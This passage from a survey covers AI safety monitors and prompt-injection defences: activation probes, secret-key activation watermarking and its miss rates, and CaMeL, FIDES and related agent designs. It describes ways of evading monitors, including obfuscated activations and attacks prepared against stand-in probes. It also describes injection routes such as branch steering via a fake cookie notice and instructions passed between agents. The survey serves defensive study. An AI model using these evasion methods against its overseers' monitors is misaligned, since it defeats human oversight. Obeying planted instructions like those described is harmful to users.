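The Swahili result shows the drawback of treating unfamiliar inputs as suspicious. A monitor that flags nearly every conversation in a language missing from its training data would be impractical for a service with users around the world. Twenty examples fixed most of the problem without reducing average recall on the seven test sets. But none of those sets contained harmful conversations in Swahili, so the study doesn't show whether the monitor would miss them with its larger benign region.

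Nobody in the study tried to evade the detector. Wanger's one-class detector, which also learned only from clean examples, failed against an informed attacker. However, an attacker who can send only text has less control over activations than Wanger's attacker had over embeddings.

### Typos and hidden harm

A monitor that reads activations can also make mistakes when nobody is attacking. *Latent Undertow* (2026) found that ordinary typos sharply change the activations at the misspelled token, and that the effect fades quickly over the following tokens. Many probes read only one position, often the last token of the prompt, so a typo there can change the probe's verdict without changing what the user means.

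The remedy is to read the activations further from the typo. The monitor adds a short piece of text after the prompt and reads the activations there, processing the added text on a separate branch so that it doesn't change the user's answer. This removed 95% of the loss in accuracy and left a gap of 0.6 percentage points, compared with 3.7 points when the probe was trained on altered text.

Deliberate evasion is harder to fix. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey and colleagues (2026) found that a model can behave harmfully while such monitors classify its activations as benign, though some probe designs resisted evasion better than others. An attacker may not need to see the provider's probe. The direction a probe learns depends mostly on the model, so anyone who trains a probe on the same model is likely to find a similar direction.

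### Activation watermarking

Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, try to remove this advantage. An ordinary probe relies on a direction that the model already associates with harm. They instead pick a direction at random, keep it secret, and train the model to use it. Following Kerckhoffs's principle, they assume the attacker may know everything about the method except the key that generated the direction.

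The provider first uses the key to draw a random vector w for each of several layers. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular. With 4,096 activations, for instance, the cosine similarity between two of them is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016. An attacker who draws a different key therefore learns almost nothing about the provider's directions.

The provider then fine-tunes the model on labelled responses. Let c(t) be the cosine similarity between the activations at token t and the secret direction, added up over the chosen layers. Training reduces

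Σₜ [KL(t) − λ r(t) c(t)] for harmful responses, and
Σₜ [KL(t) + λ r(t) c(t)] for harmless ones.

KL(t) measures how far the model's next-token predictions have moved from the original model's, so this term discourages changes in ordinary behaviour. The other term pulls activations towards the secret direction when a response is harmful and away from it when the response is harmless. λ sets the strength of the pull. The weight r(t) rises from 0 to 1 because harm tends to become more explicit as a response goes on.

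To check a new response, the provider computes a weighted average of the similarities,

T = Σₜ r(t) c(t) / Σₜ r(t),

and raises a flag if T exceeds a threshold. Suppose a four-token response has similarities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, with weights of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Then T = 1.1 / 2.5 = 0.44, and a threshold of 0.3 would flag it. Like a probe, the check takes very little computation.

### How well the secret key worked

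Aremu and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B against two text guards and an ordinary probe trained on the same data. The table shows the share of harmful responses each monitor missed at a 1% false-positive rate. In the last row, the attacker prepared prompts against a stand-in for the monitor. The stand-in for the watermark used the wrong key.

| Attack | Llama Guard 3 | Qwen3Guard | Ordinary probe | Watermark |
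|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreaks, first collection | 64% | 61% | 33% | 46% |
| Public jailbreaks, second collection | 85% | 77% | 86% | 67% |
| Requests in other languages | 66% | 39% | 62% | 34% |
| Automated attack, unaware of the monitor | 90% | 88% | 75% | 68% |
| Automated attack, informed | 85% | 79% | 93% | 37% |

The informed attacker evaded every monitor except the watermark at least 79% of the time, and the watermark more than halved that rate. Knowing the method helped the attacker against the ordinary probe, raising the probe's miss rate from 75% to 93%, as one would expect if a retrained probe finds much the same direction.

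The drop from 68% to 37% for the watermark is strange. If the key is secret, preparing against the wrong key shouldn't help the attacker, but it also shouldn't make the attack much worse than ignoring the monitor. The two tests used different prompts, which may explain some of the difference. A sensible attacker would choose the version that works better. The higher of the last two rows is 68% for the watermark and 88% to 93% for the other monitors, so the watermark still comes out ahead, but by much less than in the headline comparison.

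The monitor also missed between a third and two-thirds of the harmful responses from attacks that weren't designed to evade it. The ordinary probe did better on one collection. A service could not rely on a monitor with these miss rates as its only protection.

The 37% is an average over pairs of different keys, whose rates ranged from 24% to 59%. Aremu and colleagues think the remaining evasions come from responses that trigger the watermark only weakly, whichever key the provider uses. A secret key can't help with those, and Data Sentinel's secret key has the same limit. An attacker who prepared against four stand-in keys at once did no better against a fifth, getting 6 of 16 prompts through, although 16 is a very small sample.

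### If the attacker can query the monitor

The tests assume no-box access, so the attacker never learns whether a response was flagged. This is realistic only if the provider monitors silently. If it immediately blocks flagged answers or suspends accounts, users can see some of the monitor's decisions, and AISI's attack on Constitutional Classifiers needed only that information. Aremu and colleagues make no claims about attackers who can query the monitor.

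Activation watermarking is therefore better suited to reviewing conversations afterwards than to blocking them. High miss rates matter less for review, because an investigator may need only one flag to start looking at an account. If each harmful response has a 68% chance of going undetected, and the responses are independent, the chance that ten in a row go undetected is about 2%. However, one attacker's attempts are unlikely to be independent.

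Fine-tuning also weakens the model slightly. It reduced scores by 2.2 percentage points on a coding test and 1.7 on a mathematics test, and made little difference to general knowledge. A leaked key would be harder to replace than with Anagram, where the operator can draw a new random pattern. The watermark is part of the model, so a new key means fine-tuning the model again and setting a new threshold.

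## An agent design that restricts untrusted text instead of judging it

Activation watermarking, like the other monitoring methods described so far, tries to distinguish harmful material from harmless material. An agent can instead defend against prompt injection by treating all outside text as untrusted, however harmless it looks, and limiting what that text can affect. The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, from the Google DeepMind paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025). CaMeL does not score text for suspicion, so it restricts a planted note just as much when the note reads like ordinary office correspondence, the kind that got past prompt-injection detectors.

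### How CaMeL handles a request

An ordinary agent puts the user's request and everything it reads into one stream of text, then chooses its next action from the whole stream. CaMeL divides this work between two language models and an interpreter, which is a program that runs code:

1. A planning model receives the user's request and a description of the available tools. It writes a short program, in a restricted form of Python, that sets out which tools to call, in what order and under what conditions.
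2. The interpreter runs the program and stores whatever the tools return. The planning model doesn't read these results.
3. If the program needs a detail from a stored text, such as an address in an email, the interpreter gives the text to a second, "quarantined" model. This model can't call any tools. It returns a value in the format that the program specified.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and the people who may read it. New values inherit the labels of the values that went into them.
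5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy for that tool. It then allows the call, blocks it or asks the user.

The first three steps follow a design that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) acknowledges a flaw in his version. Planted text couldn't change the plan, but it could trick the quarantined model into returning the wrong address, which the labels are meant to catch.

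### Sending a file to an address in an email

Suppose Alice asks her agent to send the budget file to the address in Bob's latest email. The planning model writes a four-step program that gets the email, has the quarantined model find the address, fetches the file, and sends it to that address. The interpreter labels the values as follows.

| Value | Source | People who may read it |
|---|---|---|
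| Email | Bob's message | Alice, Bob |
| Address | Bob's message, through the quarantined model | Alice, Bob |
| Budget file | Alice's drive | Alice, Bob, Carol |

Suppose the policy requires the agent to ask before sending a file unless the recipient already has permission to read it. If the email contains Bob's usual address, the agent sends the file without asking.

If the email contains a planted request to delete Alice's calendar, nothing happens, because no step in the program accesses the calendar. If the planted text instead makes the quarantined model return a stranger's address, the program reaches the last step, but the interpreter stops there and prompts Alice because the stranger isn't on the file's list.

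When a program combines two values x and y into z, the labels combine too:

sources(z) = sources(x) ∪ sources(y), and readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example from a related system. Alex's agent reads a message from Priya containing sales figures and a message from Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures. Only Alex may read both messages, so the agent can't send Marco a reply based on both without asking. This rule prevents an accidental leak even though nobody has attacked the agent.

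### What CaMeL guarantees

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, state the guarantee precisely. Let u be the user's request, D the tool descriptions and P(u, D) the program that the planning model writes. Then, whatever the tools return,

the sequence of tool calls is one of the paths through P(u, D).

They call this control-flow integrity. Outside data can influence which of the program's existing branches runs, but can't add a new one. If the operator has set policies, every tool call must also satisfy them.

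Like the guarantee for monotone malware detectors, this one holds against an attacker who knows the whole design. It holds only if the user's request and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, the interpreter tracks labels correctly, and the policies forbid everything the operator would object to. It also covers only a single agent.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found gaps in CaMeL's label tracking. A program can reveal a secret by not taking a step, and CaMeL's labels miss some cases of this. CaMeL also retries failed programs in a loop outside the interpreter, where the labels don't record what each failure reveals. Garby and colleagues built an alternative with a computer-checked proof that its interpreter's label tracking has no such gaps. The proof still allows limited leakage through whether a program finishes.

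### Results on AgentDojo

Several groups have tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, the benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks that the twelve-defence study also used. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, couldn't fully reproduce the developers' figures for GPT-4o, so they reprint those figures and compare them with their own run of an undefended agent. Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, ran CaMeL on 15 models with downloadable weights, most of them small. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports another full run, and Garby and colleagues repeated the banking tasks with GPT-5.2.

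| Test | Harmless tasks completed, no defence | Harmless tasks completed, CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded against CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' figures for GPT-4o | 83.0% | 53.6% | 0% |
| *SecureClaw* | – | 29.9% | 0 of 629 |
| Xu and colleagues, average of 15 models | 59.4% | 24.9% | 20 of 13,935 |
| Garby and colleagues, policies off | – | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| Garby and colleagues, policies on | – | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |

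Without a defence, attacks succeeded 57.7% of the time in the GPT-4o comparison and 16.7% in Xu's. CaMeL stopped nearly all of them in every test, but the loss of completed tasks was large and varied widely. These lost tasks are the equivalent of a monitor's false positives.

Part of the loss comes from models that can't write working programs. In Xu's study, 68% of one small model's runs ended without a usable program. Another part comes from the policies, which nearly halved the number of banking tasks completed when they were turned on. CaMeL also needs more computation. Its developers reported about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens, while Xu and colleagues measured 3.3 times as many in total.

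The loss is smaller for stronger models. On a separate benchmark of industrial tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered scores by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They ran these tests without policies, so the results don't show whether stronger models also lose less to strict policies.

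AgentDojo's attacks are fixed and now weak. In Peters-Gill's version of the benchmark, GPT-5.5 resisted all of them with no defence. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also reduced attack success to zero by using a language model to remove suspicious passages from tool results, and their agent still completed 74% of harmless tasks. That result looks better than CaMeL's, but it depends on the model recognising attacks, and the benchmark's attacks weren't adapted to evade that model. CaMeL's guarantee about the plan doesn't depend on which attacks the benchmark contains.

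Garby and colleagues also worked out which part of the design stops which attacks. Of the 144 combinations of banking task and attack, 97 required a tool call or file that a plan for the user's task would never include. A fixed plan alone generally stops those. The other 47 could succeed within a reasonable plan, so stopping them depends on the labels and policies.

### Tasks whose plan depends on what the agent reads

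A planning model that can't read a document can't plan for the instructions in it. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. In Garby's tests, the planning model wrote a program that had a step for every tool and used the file's contents to select among them. With the policies off, the agent then followed planted instructions. Every call was in the program, so control-flow integrity held, but it no longer protected the user.

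One reply is that a planner can often anticipate what the agent will find. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, tested this on agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. Such agents normally choose each click after seeing the result of the last one. The paper's planner instead writes branches in advance for events such as a cookie notice or a failed click. The programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for AgentDojo tasks, and roughly half of each program never ran. The restricted agents kept up to 57% of the performance that leading models reach without the restriction. Planning ahead therefore works for predictable interruptions, though with a large loss of performance, but it can't help when only a document's author knows what the next step should be.

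Microsoft's system, FIDES, keeps the labels but drops the fixed plan. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which introduced FIDES, reports a "modest loss in utility" on AgentDojo. In Microsoft's released version, developers can let the main model read outside text directly, so the agent can adapt to what it reads. Once the model reads such text, the whole run counts as untrusted, and the most sensitive tools, which don't accept untrusted input, work only if a person approves the call.

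### Who writes the policies

CaMeL's developers concede that somebody has to write and maintain the policies. In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) point out that the guarantee depends on each tool's policy being correct and complete. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking such policies through.

Girrens and Wang replace tool-by-tool policies with a general rule. Every value has a level of secrecy and a level of trustworthiness, and a value can't influence an action that requires more trust than the value has. No attack on AgentDojo succeeded, but enforcing the rule cut the share of harmless tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%, because many ordinary tasks require acting on outside information, which the rule forbids.

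Letting the agent's own model write the rules takes fewer resources but is unsafe. Xu and colleagues tested three defences that do this, and attacks succeeded on 11 to 14 of the 15 models, depending on the defence. Their own design, CapLite, uses fixed code to derive its rules from the tool descriptions. If a recipient, amount or destination doesn't appear in the user's request, the agent asks for confirmation. None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded, and CapLite used fewer tokens than the undefended agent. It completed only 28.1% of harmless tasks, about the same as CaMeL, partly because the test counted every request for confirmation as a failure. Alice never typed Bob's address, so CapLite would have asked her to confirm it even though nothing was wrong.

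### Users who approve everything

Strict rules produce more of these interruptions, and people who see them constantly may start approving everything. Microsoft also warns that routine approvals make people less vigilant. It recommends asking only when approval matters, for example when information would reach someone who couldn't previously see it, and showing the user where untrusted data came from.

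A planner can also avoid some requests for human approval by taking the labels into account. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) tested one such planner, PRUDENTIA, which needed far fewer human decisions than FIDES on tasks that depend on outside data. People should find it easier to take each request seriously when there are fewer, but the number of requests doesn't measure how often people approve one they should reject.

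### Harm that stays within the plan

An attacker can still do damage through steps that the plan allows. For example, planted text might distort a summary. Foerster and colleagues demonstrated a more serious attack, which they call branch steering. A fake cookie notice inside an advertisement sent the agent to a malicious website. The plan already had a branch for closing cookie notices, so the attacker only had to get the agent to take it.

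Policies are the usual defense, but they only work for actions with a clear meaning. A policy can restrict who receives an email, but it is hard to write one for a click, which could do anything. Foerster and colleagues therefore tried two other checks, comparing the screenshot with the web page's code and consulting a second model, and showed that attackers could fool both. These checks have the same weakness as a monitor because they must judge whether something looks right.

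Some harmful instructions exactly match what the user asked for. Attacks on Garby's agent succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay the bill described in a file, and an attacker had replaced the bill. CaMeL's threat model excludes this case. An agent can either refuse to act on the contents of any file, which makes the user's request impossible to fulfill, or try to judge whether the bill is genuine.

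### Agents that call other agents

Many systems now have one agent that delegates work to others. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that running CaMeL on each agent separately doesn't protect the whole system. One agent may include outside data in its instructions to another, which treats them as a trusted request. Across five models, running CaMeL separately on each agent reduced the attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, and every remaining successful attack passed from one agent to another in this way.

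Their remedy is to send instructions and data separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool result, and data keeps its labels when it moves to another agent. No attack succeeded after this change. Girrens and Wang do something similar for agents that remember earlier requests. The planner receives a description of each stored result but not its contents, and the result keeps its original labels. In their tests spanning several requests, 0.2% of attacks succeeded.

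### Use in products

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) reports that the company added FIDES as an experimental feature to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft has also worked with GitHub on experimental support for FIDES in the coding assistant Copilot CLI. By default, the Agent Framework treats results from unlabeled tools as trusted, so a developer who forgets to label a tool removes protection without any warning. Microsoft is considering treating those results as untrusted by default.

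Google's Chrome browser uses only part of this design. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) describes a separate model that approves or rejects each action the agent proposes. It receives information about the action but no unfiltered web content, a restriction partly inspired by CaMeL. This model is also a monitor, but web pages can't address it directly. Chrome also limits which websites the agent can use for a task. But the main planning model still reads web pages, and Parker calls it inherently vulnerable to prompt injection. Google might have stopped short of full isolation to avoid the kind of performance loss that Foerster's agents had.

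### When the user is the attacker

All these designs protect a user from other people's text. Xu's group states that it trusts the user's request, as do Girrens and Wang. CaMeL must trust it too, because the request determines the plan. If a user asks for something harmful, the planning model may write a program that does it, and no label will indicate a problem.

The same problem can affect a user who means no harm. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) notes that fixing the plan in advance doesn't stop injections in the user's own prompt. If Alice pastes a web page into her request, the planning model treats all of it as coming from her.

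Limiting a user's tools doesn't prevent a chatbot from telling them how to make a weapon. The answer itself is harmful, so there may be no tool call to block, and the request comes from the user, whose instructions the system is supposed to follow. To refuse such requests, a service still has to judge their content, using its model's training or a monitor.
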